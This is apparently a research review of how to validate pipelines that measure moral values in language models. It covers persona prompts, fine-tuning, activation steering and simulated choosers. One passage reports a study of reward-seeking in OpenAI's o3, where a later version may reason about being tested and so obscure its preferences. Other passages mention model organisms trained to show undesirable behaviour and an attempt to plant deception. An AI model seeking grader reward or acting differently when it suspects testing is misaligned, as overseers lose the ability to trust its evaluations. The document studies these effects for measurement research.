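Instead, adding the loyalty direction flattened the profile. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, all five foundation scores ended up within 0.13 points of one another. Gemma 4's loyalty score rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by 8.4 and purity by 5.9, while care and fairness each fell by almost 8. Subtracting the loyalty direction should have lowered loyalty but raised it by 1.0. Steering towards the binding cluster as a whole slightly lowered Gemma 4's scores on all three binding foundations and reduced care from 34.7 to 17.1.

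The first reading is much more likely here. The same questionnaire, scored the same way, had shown contrasts of 20 or more in all three models when a persona supplied the values, so the pipeline could register such a pattern. The steering probably disrupted the models' ability to answer instead of giving them a value. The steering settings also make this plausible. Andersen and Dichas chose the strength of five by testing NorMistral-7B, a model that had failed the attention check, and used one layer and one pair of sentences throughout. They acknowledge that averaging over many pairs might have worked better.

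The flattened profiles also show why a model's closeness to people is a poor measure of success. When Andersen and Dichas subtracted the loyalty direction, the intervention failed, yet Gemma 4's distance from the Norwegian average fell from 5.42 to 1.87.

### Is the model only obeying?

One objection to persona prompts is that they measure obedience, since the model reports the values it was told to have. *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, by Hyland, Newsham and Prince, is an unusually clear example. They gave GPT-4o mini a persona for each of Schwartz's ten values and another for its rejection, plus a neutral one, and ran each 300 times on a 57-item questionnaire. The prompt told the model that it had been designed to have a certain personality, such as "an individual who values power". It then asked how well each statement reflected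 the personality "that has been given to you", which is close to a reading comprehension task.

All the targeted scores moved in the planned direction compared with the neutral persona. Each persona also included three descriptive terms, which a program had selected by their similarity to the value's name. Some of the terms were odd. The hedonism persona was "characterised by moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity", and the persona that rejects power by "weakness, knowledge, fairy". The hedonism score still rose strongly, so the value's name probably caused most of the effect.

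To test a pipeline, it is enough for the model to answer as a power-seeking person would, even if it does so only because it was instructed to. Hyland and colleagues' most useful results concern values that the prompt didn't mention. Personas for conformity, security and tradition produced profiles similar to one another and to those of personas that reject stimulation and self-direction, the opposite values on Schwartz's circle. A pipeline that recovers this arrangement can detect a circle when one is present. The arrangement could come from the meanings of the words, so it is no evidence that the model's own values form a circle. Hyland and colleagues likewise describe the profiles as simulations rather than stable motives.

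Models also don't always follow the values stated in a prompt. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, both without guidance and with a ranked list of moral rules to follow strictly. One list put minimising harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. Others put avoiding direct personal harm above minimising total harm. Stating the rules raised each model's average score by only 0.013 to 0.050, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives higher-ranked rules more weight.

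The models' failure to follow instructions was clearest in dilemmas where one death would save five people. All ten models pulled a lever to divert a trolley in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone onto the tracks, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of runs, even when their instructions required the push. Compliance also fell sharply when the action was throwing a person out of a lifeboat or taking a healthy patient's organs. Singh and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is plausible because the numbers of lives were the same and only the directness of the harm changed.

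For each combination of model, dilemma and list, they also compared the model's most likely action with the best action under the list. Depending on the model, 14.0% to 27.4% of cases were wrong both with and without the instructions, and 47.0% to 60.0% changed from wrong to right when the model had them. The rise in average scores greatly understates this effect, perhaps because the score gives substantial credit to actions that satisfy only some of the rules. A persona control can also understate an effect if its statistic barely changes when the answers change.

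The remaining cases, about a quarter, were already correct before planting. They can't count as recovered values, because the pipeline would have produced the same result without any planting. A good persona therefore describes something that the model doesn't already do. Some of the persistent errors may also come from the measurement. Singh and colleagues scored every refusal as a choice to do nothing, and gpt-oss-20b refused 19.0% of prompts.

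A more serious limitation of persona controls is that an explicit instruction is much easier to detect than a value the model has on its own. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) demonstrates this for reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it thinks its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output in training. In one test, the prompt for a short programming task stated that the grader preferred one coding style, such as double quotes, and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the alternative. A second version swapped the preferences. The researchers measured how much more often the model used a style when it was the grader's stated preference.

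To validate this test, they planted a preference by telling the model that its "only objective" was to maximise one party's satisfaction. The test identified the planted party every time, mostly with differences of 90 percentage points or more. They then removed this instruction and compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run, expecting the late one to seek reward more. Both versions favoured the grader, but neither did so consistently more than the other. When the parties' preferences were in the user's message, the early version showed the larger difference with the grader set against OpenAI's leadership (50 points, compared with 48), and the late version showed the larger difference with the grader set against users (69 points, compared with 56). When the preferences were elsewhere in the prompt, the early version showed the larger differences.

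Højmark and colleagues argue that the successful control rules out a mechanical flaw in the test, and that the late version probably reasons more about being tested, which obscures its preferences. That may be right, and their other method, which plants beliefs about the grader through training, did find the expected order. But the control covered only overwhelming preferences, so it doesn't show that the test could rank two models whose preferences differ moderately. Showing that would require planting preferences of graded strength. The expected order may itself be wrong, since it rests on a hypothesis about training and on the other method.

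Models also differ in how well they follow instructions. The late version did worse than the early one on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, and its differences were smaller even when the directive specified whom to please. A comparison based on prompts can therefore make one model's values seem weaker when the model is only less responsive to instructions. Giving both models the same planted directive at least reveals this problem.

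### When a questionnaire certifies itself

A subtler objection is that the check is circular. The tester uses the persona to validate the questionnaire, but may have no evidence that the persona took effect except the questionnaire score. This matters little when the pipeline recovers a detailed pattern that the tester wrote down in advance, because a faulty pipeline would be unlikely to produce that pattern by accident. The circularity is a bigger problem when the pipeline fails to recover the pattern, because the tester can always say that the persona was badly written.

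Suppose a team writes 20 personas and its pipeline recovers 12 of them. If the team discards the other eight as failed plantings, it will report a sensitivity of 12 out of 12, or 100%. But if readers who haven't seen the questionnaire scores judge from free-text answers that 16 of the personas took effect, including all 12 that the pipeline recovered, the sensitivity is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Rewriting each persona until the questionnaire gives the desired score also inflates the sensitivity, and is harder to spot because no failures remain on record.

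Hyland and colleagues, for example, used a persona meant to reject achievement. The model gave nearly every item one of the two lowest ratings, and they judged the persona unsuccessful because its profile didn't fit Schwartz's circle. They were probably right, since the prompt described the respondent as "incapable" and "stupid". But they based this judgment on the questionnaire under test, and the same reasoning could excuse a real failure of the questionnaire.

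The case also shows how a narrow success criterion can pass a broken persona. The persona's achievement score was far below the neutral persona's (t = −50.66, against a threshold of about 3.12), so it counted as a significant effect in the intended direction. Almost any value would have passed the same test, because all the persona's scores were near the bottom of the scale. A criterion that compared achievement with the other values would have detected the problem.

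If two instruments agree on the effect of a prompt, the result is less likely to depend on the wording of one set of items. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to strengthen or remove Schwartz's values in GPT-4o, and measured the change with both a Schwartz questionnaire and ValueBench, a separate set of value tests. The two could still agree for the wrong reason if the model only has to recognise the name of a value to answer both as prompted.

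Better evidence comes from the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who placed 25 copies of the model in a simulated community where they worked, exchanged messages, and could give each other resources or attack. Removing benevolence from all of them made the population collapse quickly, and strengthening it restored stability. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from the model's effect on people. Lyu, Kim and colleagues gave one version of GPT-4o rule-based moral principles and another version principles based on consequences, and confirmed in a separate validation study that each version's answers matched its principles. When 124 people then discussed 20 dilemmas with one version or the other, their own judgments moved towards that version's principles.

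Both experiments show that planting the values affected something other than questionnaire answers, though neither shows that the values were more than instructions the model followed. If a questionnaire found no difference between the two versions that Lyu and colleagues built, the reason would probably not be that the planting had failed.

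## Planting a value by training or by changing activations

A persona prompt stays in the model's context while it answers, so the model processes the planted value and the questionnaire together. Fine-tuning makes that text unnecessary by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns its input into probabilities. The change persists in every new conversation, so the pipeline can send the planted model exactly the same prompts as an ordinary one, with no persona for the model to match against the items. But the tester knows less about what was planted, because nobody can read a value from changed weights as they can from a prompt.

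Two kinds of training are common. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees a question with the desired answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. Direct preference optimization uses two answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the model in training, $x$ the question, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ the two answers, training minimises

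$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. With either method, researchers often leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation.

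### The procedure

A team that wants to plant "loyalty above care" to test a questionnaire pipeline needs training data that share neither items nor format with the questionnaire. The data could be requests for advice in which someone must either stand by a friend or spare a stranger some harm, with preferred replies that side with the friend. If the team instead trained on the questionnaire's format, ratings from 0 to 5, the model might learn only to produce a high digit after a sentence about loyalty. The questionnaire would detect that habit, but that would be poor evidence that it can detect a value.

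The team also trains a matched neutral model with the same settings and the same amount of data in the same style, but this data is about choices with no moral content, such as which of two routes to take. It repeats both kinds of training with several random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. It then does the installation check, using a pass mark it wrote down beforehand, and runs the pipeline on all the models only after that check.

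Comparing the planted models with neutral models instead of the original can considerably change the estimated effect of planting. Suppose the original model scores 16 out of 30 on loyalty, three planted models score 22, 24 and 26, and three neutral ones score 19, 21 and 23. The planted models average 8 points more than the original but only 3 more than the neutral models, which differ from one another by up to 4.

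### From survey ratings to dilemmas and games

In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) deliberately broke the rule about shared formats to test whether training on survey answers alone changes how a model judges real situations. They produced 594 statements expressing 20 values, many of them subdivisions of Schwartz's values, and combined the statements with differently worded rating instructions to get 16,000 training examples. To lower a value, they changed the ratings of its statements to a low number, such as 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and kept the model's own ratings for all other statements. They did this for one value at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B.

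On statements not used in training, ratings of the targeted value fell by an average of 2.03 points in Llama, 2.24 in Qwen and 1.87 in Falcon. Ratings of the other values changed by only 0.12 to 0.21 points. This is good evidence that the training generalised to new statements, but it can't serve as an installation check for a questionnaire, because the test used the same rating prompts as the training.

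A more independent test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and predicted the verdicts of people who hold that value strongly or weakly. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses a friend a large loan. Readers who care a great deal about personal security should side with the writer, and those who care little about it should side with the friend. Nie and colleagues measured how far the probabilities of the verdicts moved in the predicted direction. The average gain was 11.4 percentage points in Qwen, 2.9 in Llama and 0.9 in Falcon. Even in Qwen, the actual shift was smaller than this figure suggests, because the measure adds the loss of one verdict to the gain of the other, so moving 10 points of probability from one verdict to its opposite counts as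 a gain of 20.

The averages also hide cases where the two tests disagree. In Falcon, the ratings for personal security fell by 2.23 points, but the Reddit verdicts moved 6.4 points in the wrong direction. If a team used this model as a positive control, a rating questionnaire would probably show low concern for personal security, and the team would count that as detecting the planted value. But the only evidence that the value had been planted would also come from ratings. The answer key for this model should therefore make the much narrower claim that it "gives low ratings to statements about personal security".

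An installation check can also test a different value from the one that was trained, even if both have the same name. The training statements for interpersonal conformity were about politeness, such as saying please and thank you, but GPT-4o applied the label to posts about relationships and boundaries in general. Lowering this value moved Qwen's verdicts 7.2 points in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to this mismatch. Their explanation is plausible because verdicts moved as intended in all three models for dependability, where the statements and posts were about the same kind of situation. For some values, the check used too few posts. Only ten concerned societal security, although its ratings dropped the most of any value when averaged over the three models.

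Nie and colleagues also had the models play 134 text-based adventure games in which players can seek power or harm other characters. For these tests they planted whole value profiles, including one meant to reduce power-seeking, which gave the lowest rating to dominance and wealth and a high rating to concern for others. In Qwen, this profile had a large effect on behaviour very unlike answering a survey. It lowered the power-seeking score from 128 to 102 and the score for harm to others from 194 to 102, where 100 is the average of a player who acts at random. But in Llama, the profile meant to reduce moral violations raised them slightly, from 88.5 to 91.7, as did the other three profiles, including the one meant to encourage ruthless play. Because profiles with opposite values changed the score in the same direction, the cause is probably something about the training rather than the values.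 The five repeats of each game test varied the model's random choice of actions but not the training, so they don't show how much the results would differ with another training run.

### What neutral training can do to a score

The comparison model in these experiments was trained on its own unchanged ratings. It had as much training in the rating format as the planted models did, which rules out an effect of the format alone. However, it already gave most of those answers before training, so its weights probably changed much less. A closer match would be a model trained to make equally large changes in its ratings of something without moral content, such as statements about gardening.

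This matters because training on harmless material can shift a score by itself. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. They fine-tuned four models on four tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, once with political texts and once with non-political ones. They gave the questionnaire to the original and fine-tuned models with ten prompts and eight combinations of sampling settings, and collected 2,693 completed tests.

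Counting both scales, training on non-political texts shifted the score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and training on political texts did so in 24 of 32. A significant difference between a fine-tuned model and the original is therefore almost no evidence that the content of the training data caused it.

The counts don't show how large the shifts were, and the study didn't try to plant a particular position with the political texts. Deliberately planting a conservative or socialist outlook might well produce a shift that stands out from those seen after neutral training. The significance tests also treat up to 80 results from one fine-tuned model as separate observations, so they establish that this particular model differs from the original, but not that repeating the training would produce the same shift. Kamal and colleagues did train each model three times on one non-political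 dataset and found no significant differences between the runs, which is reassuring for that dataset.

### Planting one value and getting several

Neutral training helps separate the planted value from side effects that any training would have, but other side effects come from the value itself. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, planted 15 values, including honesty, creativity, justice and deception, in eight models. They took existing pairs of answers and had a Mistral model list the values in each answer. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and trained the models to prefer that answer. They then asked for 6,360 pieces of writing about political issues and had the same Mistral model list the values in each piece.

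Using the same model to label the training data and the trained model's responses weakens this as a check that the value was installed. If Mistral mislabels follow-up questions as curiosity, the training data will contain many of them, the trained model will produce more of them, and Mistral will label those as curiosity too. People who checked a sample of the training data found the intended value in 77% of the examples on average, but the rate was only 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy, compared with 99% for violence. Arora and colleagues suggest that people overlook empathy because they expect it of every chatbot. Even if that is true, a tester who wants a known value should start with one that readers can recognise.

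The study also compared training with prompting. The table gives the percentage of texts that expressed the planted value, averaged over all 15 values. The instruct models are versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Nothing planted | Prompt only | Training only | Prompt and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| OLMo 2, base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
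| Mistral Nemo, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1, instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Nemo, instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

Training is the only method that works alone on base models, but on instruct models it added less than two percentage points by itself. An essay on cryptocurrency has little room for humour or empathy, so somewhat low figures are expected, but the same task produced much higher ones with a prompt. The training was therefore weak, at least at these settings, and if a questionnaire found nothing in those models, that would be little evidence against the questionnaire.

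Arora and colleagues were unable to plant deception or violence. When they combined a prompt with training to plant deception, the post-trained models most often expressed transparency and accountability instead. Violence was not among the five most frequent values in either the base or the post-trained models. They attribute the deception result to earlier safety training. Small datasets may also have contributed, since there were only 1,780 pairs for deception and 637 for violence, compared with more than 66,000 for empathy.

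Models in which a value was successfully planted often expressed related values too. Those trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice expressed fairness. However, the base models seem to express empathy regardless of which value is planted, since it was among the five most frequent values for 12 of the 14 other planted values, including violence. Innovation is more likely to result from the planted value, because it appeared only after training for creativity or curiosity. Part of that effect could still come from the labelling, if Mistral tends to label the same sentence with both innovation and the planted value.

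The planted values changed other behaviour too. Models with any of the 15 values used more empathetic and validating language than the originals. Planting honesty or empathy made the models refuse more harmful requests, and planting creativity made them refuse fewer, even fewer than planting violence did. The rise in validating language is so uniform that it may have nothing to do with the values. All the models learned from the same four collections of answers, and training a neutral model on random pairs from those collections would show whether the collections alone were enough to cause the rise.

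Spillover makes a positive control harder to score. If a team plants justice and the pipeline reports a rise in both justice and fairness, the fairness finding may be correct. Counting it as an error would make a good pipeline look bad, but excusing every unexpected finding as spillover would mean that no pipeline could fail. The team can avoid both mistakes by listing the neighbouring values it expects to rise and including them in the installation check. It should also choose a pattern that spillover is unlikely to produce. "Loyalty up, authority down" is a harder test than "loyalty up", because an effect that raises both values would not produce it.

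### The value that the examples could also fit

A set of training examples is usually consistent with more than one preference. If the loyal reply in every example is also the more formal one, a model could learn to prefer loyalty, formality or some mixture and still perform perfectly on the training data.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models infer a user's values or the surface features that accompany them. They showed nine models a series of choices by an imaginary user who always preferred one value paired with one surface feature, for example avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language. Then they swapped the features, so that the model had to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. The models followed the value in only 30% of cases, compared with the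 50% expected if they had no preference.

The share was about the same with 5, 20 and 40 examples. Telling the models to generalise from the underlying value raised it only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The share also varied by value, from below 30% for fidelity and self-improvement to 51% for tradition. People who knew what each option was supposed to express matched the descriptions to the options with 98% accuracy, so the values were clear enough in the text. The models also did well when told which values the choices embodied, so Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in inferring the value from a pattern of choices.

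The experiment establishes that a tester can't use agreement with the training examples to determine whether a model has learned the value or the surface feature. It doesn't establish that training on values fails 70% of the time, because the models saw the examples in a prompt and their weights didn't change, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge. The value and the surface feature were also perfectly correlated, which is rare in real data. Since both fitted every example, predicting from the surface feature wasn't strictly a mistake.

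A positive control depends on the tester knowing which value the model holds, but after training the tester knows only the data and the value they were meant to teach. If the model learned formality instead of loyalty, a questionnaire that finds no preference for loyalty is correct, but its result is scored as a miss and sensitivity looks too low. Scoring can also count a false detection as correct. If the loyal replies in training all mentioned family, the model may have learned to favour any text about family. Some loyalty items also mention family, so the pipeline would report loyalty, and that result would be scored as a correct detection. Retraining with new seeds doesn't solve either problem, because every run uses the same examples.

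A careful team would use two remedies for correlations between the planted value and other features. The first is to balance the training data, so that the loyal reply is formal in half of the examples and informal in the other half, and likewise for length, position and topic. The second is to use swapped pairs as an installation check, because nobody can balance every feature. If the model prefers the loyal option in 90% of cases when that option is formal but only 40% when it is informal, the preference depends heavily on formality. If both rates are around 80%, formality doesn't explain the preference, and the team can test the next feature.

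### Criteria for a usable planted model

A planted model can pass all these checks and still be a poor test case because training has damaged it in other ways. Safety researchers have the same problem with model organisms, which are models they train to show an undesirable behaviour so they can study it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that such a model should meet three criteria and give a measure for each. The last column of the table applies the criteria to a planted moral profile.

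| Criterion | Measures for model organisms | Equivalent for "loyalty above care" |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is installed | How often it occurs when its trigger is present and when the trigger is absent | Siding with a friend when loyalty and care conflict, and ordinary answers when loyalty isn't at stake |
| Capabilities are intact | General knowledge, accuracy in the field concerned, quality of conversation | The same general tests, plus questions about the facts of each dilemma and a questionnaire's attention items |
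| Output is natural | Whether a judge can tell the model's reasoning from the original's, and whether its activations on ordinary web text reveal the training goal | The same two tests, on mathematics problems and on text with no moral content |

The condition without the trigger is easy to neglect, but it is needed to tell a planted bias from a general habit. One of the planted behaviours was a bias towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and a model that recommends aggressive treatment for everyone would score perfectly when the trigger is present. Likewise, a model that praises loyalty in reply to every question has a verbal habit rather than a ranking of values. Wang and colleagues prevented this by adding 500 training examples without the trigger to 1,500 with it. They also made the biased answer medically correct in about half of the examples with the trigger. The model wouldn't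 have to learn the bias if that answer were always correct, and it would lose too much medical accuracy if the answer were always wrong. Planting a moral profile this way means including both dilemmas where the original model already sides with the friend and dilemmas where it doesn't.

Capability needs a separate test because the planted behaviour reveals little about it. Two models in the study both showed their planted behaviour in 71% of cases, but in ordinary conversation one repeated itself and the other responded normally. A moral questionnaire might find no stable profile in the model that repeated itself, and that result would be correct because the model is broken.

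The last criterion matters most for pipelines that read internal states. If training leaves such a strong trace that the activations indicate loyalty even while the model processes a recipe, a probe will easily find the planted value. Its detection rate will then overstate how well it detects values that arose through ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of training. Models from preference optimization kept more of their medical accuracy than those from supervised fine-tuning, for all three biases that the team planted. Mixing in general conversation data, which other researchers recommend for reducing traces in the activations, made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's in all six comparisons. The best results came from merging the trained weights $W_{\text{planted}}$ with the original weights $W_0$:

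$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

In one model with the age bias, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the planted behaviour about as frequent, but at 0.6 and below it was too rare to count as installed. As $q$ fell over the whole range, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. A team that plants a moral profile could use the same method to find the smallest weight change that still passes its installation check.

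These criteria don't guarantee a fair test. Among models with a racial bias, the activations of those with higher medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but among models with a gender bias, the activations of those that conversed better revealed less. So there is no simple rule for correcting a detection rate for damage to the model. Wang and colleagues also warn that the measures are only proxies for realism, and that a developer could optimise them without making the model more realistic.

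Damage to a model's preferences is a particular concern when measuring values. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested existing model organisms and found that most had much less coherent preferences than the models they came from. The model organisms also followed instructions less well, although most still did well on a general knowledge test. In one group of models, 15% of completions mentioned fictional names from the training data, often in reply to unrelated questions. The paper is an informal note from a few weeks of work, and commenters disputed how much it proves. One thought the loss of coherence might be real but the other evidence of damage was weak.

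Loss of coherence matters here because a pipeline that fits utilities to forced choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did, reports a ranking only if the choices are reasonably consistent. If training plants "loyalty first" but also makes the model's choices erratic, the pipeline will find no ranking, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the pipeline lacks sensitivity. Running it on the neutral models would help detect this problem, provided the original model had a consistent ranking.

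### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering, unlike training, leaves the weights alone. Yu and colleagues used it to test whether their directions for the moral foundations influence answers. Their material consisted of more than 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, and a similar number about breaches of social convention. They calculated a direction $v$ for each foundation at every layer, with the breaches of convention as the contrast, and scaled it to length 1. To steer, they added a multiple of it to the activation $h$ at the last token of the prompt:

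$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The same $\alpha$ can have a slight effect on one model and an overwhelming effect on another, because the typical size of activations varies greatly between models. So Yu and colleagues expressed the strength as $\rho$, the ratio of $\alpha$ to the average length of the activations at that layer, and kept $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0.2. Within this range, none of the 11 models they checked lost more than 2.25 percentage points on a general knowledge test. These precautions may explain why they avoided the flattened profiles that Andersen and Dichas got from a single pair of sentences and a fixed strength.

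The outcome was the model's score on a newer version of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, calculated from the probabilities of the answer options. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering towards a foundation raised its score and steering away lowered it, roughly in proportion to the steering strength. The scenarios satisfy the rule about separate materials because they are separate from the questionnaire items and don't ask for ratings. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though, steering at the same strength moved the care score almost six times as far as the authority score. If a pipeline missed a steered authority value, the most likely reason would be that the steering had barely taken effect.

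The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it seems, because Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one where the questionnaire score responded most strongly in the right direction. The scores involve no random sampling, and almost any small change to a network produces a roughly proportional response. A random direction would raise the score at some layers and lower it at others, so a search through 30 or more layers would often find one that looks successful. Putting random directions of the same length through the same procedure would show how much of the result is due to the search.

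A second experiment is stronger because Yu and colleagues fixed the layer before the test. They chose it with the moral foundations questionnaire, steered along the difference between care and authority, and then gave the models a Schwartz questionnaire. Steering towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across 14 models, 43 of the 56 changes in these four values had the expected sign. The failures were concentrated in a few models, including the base version of Mistral 7B, where all four values moved the wrong way. On a single question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved in the expected direction.

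The changes were also small. The largest slope in the expected direction was −1.205, for conformity in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which amounts to a change of 0.24 points on a rating scale at the maximum strength of 0.2. For universalism in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the change is 0.008 points, which still counts as a success if only the sign matters. These results are encouraging for some models as a check that the value was installed, but a tester should also require a minimum size of change.

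Spillover affects steering too, and a model's activations can help predict where. Yu and colleagues measured how well activations in 14 models separate Reddit posts about different foundations. Loyalty and authority were very close together in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the distance between them was 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 between purity and authority. Steering a model towards loyalty will therefore probably raise authority as well, as it did in Gemma 4 in the Norwegian study. Care or purity would be easier to plant separately.

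Steering has one serious limitation for pipelines that read internal states. Suppose the pipeline measures loyalty by projecting the activation onto the direction $v$ and the tester plants loyalty by adding $\alpha v$ at the same layer. Since $v$ has length 1, the new reading is

$$v \cdot h' = v \cdot h + \alpha$$

The reading rises by exactly $\alpha$ whatever $v$ stands for, so the pipeline would pass this test even if the direction had nothing to do with loyalty. The test would be less circular if the tester steered at an earlier layer, used a direction from different texts, and confirmed that the model's written answers had changed. Training is usually better for such pipelines because the tester doesn't have to decide in advance where in the network the value should be.

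## Simulated choosers whose ranking is known

A trained or steered model may not hold the value that the tester meant to plant. A simulated chooser avoids this problem. It is a short program that answers forced choices according to a ranking written into its code, so the tester knows the exact ranking and how consistently the chooser follows it. The tester can then check whether an analysis of the answers returns that ranking, which is a form of parameter recovery. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of travel choices, describes the procedure as generating artificial data from known "true" values, fitting the model to those data, and comparing the estimates with the originals.

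### Planting a ranking in a program

Suppose a team fits utilities to forced choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did. It gives a simulated chooser a mean utility of 1 for loyalty, 0 for care and −1 for purity, with every variance equal to 1. By their formula, the chooser picks loyalty over care 76% of the time, care over purity 76% and loyalty over purity 92%. The chooser answers 20 times for each pair with these probabilities, and the team runs the answers through the code it uses for language models. If the code returns loyalty, care and purity in that order, with roughly equal gaps, it has recovered the planted ranking. The team then repeats the test with other rankings, smaller gaps and fewer answers.

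The repetition is needed because an analysis can recover some values much better than others. *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (2026) planted four values in a simulated market. The estimate of one was 0.35, exactly as planted, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimate of another was 2.29 instead of 2.00, with a standard deviation of 0.31. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people work out what others value, simulated choosers with one to nine parameters and also found uneven recovery. A single correlation across all values can therefore be high even when one value is hardly recovered. The same paper chose its planted values sensibly, by fitting its model to 73 real participants and using the results as the true values of simulated ones. A team studying language models could do the same to test recovery in the range where its real results lie.

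Simulated answers take very little compute to generate, so a team can easily run the 59 independent trials that, if all are detections, support a claim of 95% sensitivity. Like other synthetic data, though, these answers don't come from prompting a model, so they test only the analysis. *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* describes its result as "computational recoverability under the specified simulator, not empirical identification".

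### AllotNet's planted population

The largest recent example concerns people's moral judgments rather than a language model's. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a statistical model meant to learn from Allot, a study of how people would distribute scarce humanitarian aid. Allot scores each option on seven ethical criteria, and AllotNet estimates how much weight people give to each criterion. Real participants' true weights are unknown, so Nowak first chose a set of weights and then built an artificial population from them.

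The population has eight moral types, each with its own weights, spread over five regional groups. It also has planted biases, such as a tendency to favour one's own group. A program ran these artificial participants through the study's real server software, which produced 5.6 million sessions and 98 million usable choices. AllotNet's training data did not include the planted values, and a separate script compared them with its estimates.

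AllotNet passed all sixteen checks Nowak specified in advance, although about half concern other parts of the system, such as a planner for aid budgets. It put the seven criteria in exactly the planted order (rank correlation 1.000). It recovered the eight types only partly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.671, where 1 means the two groupings are identical and about 0 means they agree no better than chance. Labelling each recovered group with its most common planted type gives the right label for 83.5% of sessions, and most of the confusion is between two pairs of types.

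Some pass marks were lenient. The types needed only an index above 0.25 to pass. One planted cultural difference came out larger than it should have, but passed because the check only set a minimum. Nowak also points out that another check allows a slightly worse result than the one stated in its title. Other researchers can't yet judge most of this, because Nowak is withholding the planted values, the names of the criteria and several pass marks until August 2030. This is reasonable because participants who knew the scoring might answer differently, but for now readers have to trust Nowak's report of the exact match.

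Before training, Nowak checked that careful planning made a difference in the artificial world, and found that a planner with full knowledge did 1.39 times as well as an equal split of the money. Without that check, the later finding that AllotNet's planner achieved 99.4% of the best known result would have meant little, because an equal split might have come just as close. Tests with a planted ranking would benefit from a similar check that a different ranking would have produced noticeably different answers.

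Nobody has trained AllotNet on real data yet. Allot had collected only 206 responses by late August 2026, and Nowak treats them all as internal testing. The real study should yield several thousand comparisons per subgroup, whereas AllotNet trained on 93 million artificial choices. The perfect rank correlation is therefore weak evidence of what AllotNet could recover from the real study. Repeating the recovery test with a few thousand artificial choices would be more informative. Nowak also plans to compare AllotNet with an established method for small samples on the real study's data.

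### When the generator and the fitted model agree too well

Recovery is easier if the program that generates the answers makes the same assumptions as the model that analyses them. In AllotNet the two are nearly the same. The generator gives each option $a$ a score $u_a$, which is mainly a weighted sum over the criteria. It then adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by a constant $\tau$, and usually picks the option with the highest total. It is a standard mathematical result that this procedure chooses $a$ with probability

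$$P(a) = \frac{e^{u_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u_b/\tau}}$$

AllotNet also calculates its probabilities with a formula of this form, mainly from weighted sums. It has eight sets of weights, one for each planted type, so it didn't have to learn how many types there were. It doesn't match the generator completely, because the generator has extra rules for skipping a question, refusing every option or splitting the budget.

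The recovery of the types also depends on a convenient link between morals and answering habits. AllotNet sorts sessions into types by their context, which includes the country, the time taken to answer and the share of skipped questions. The generator gives each moral type its own habits, such as how carefully its members answer and how often they skip, so AllotNet can identify a type partly by its answering style. It will do worse on real people if their morals have little to do with how fast they answer. Nowak could measure how much worse by giving all eight types the same habits and rerunning the test.

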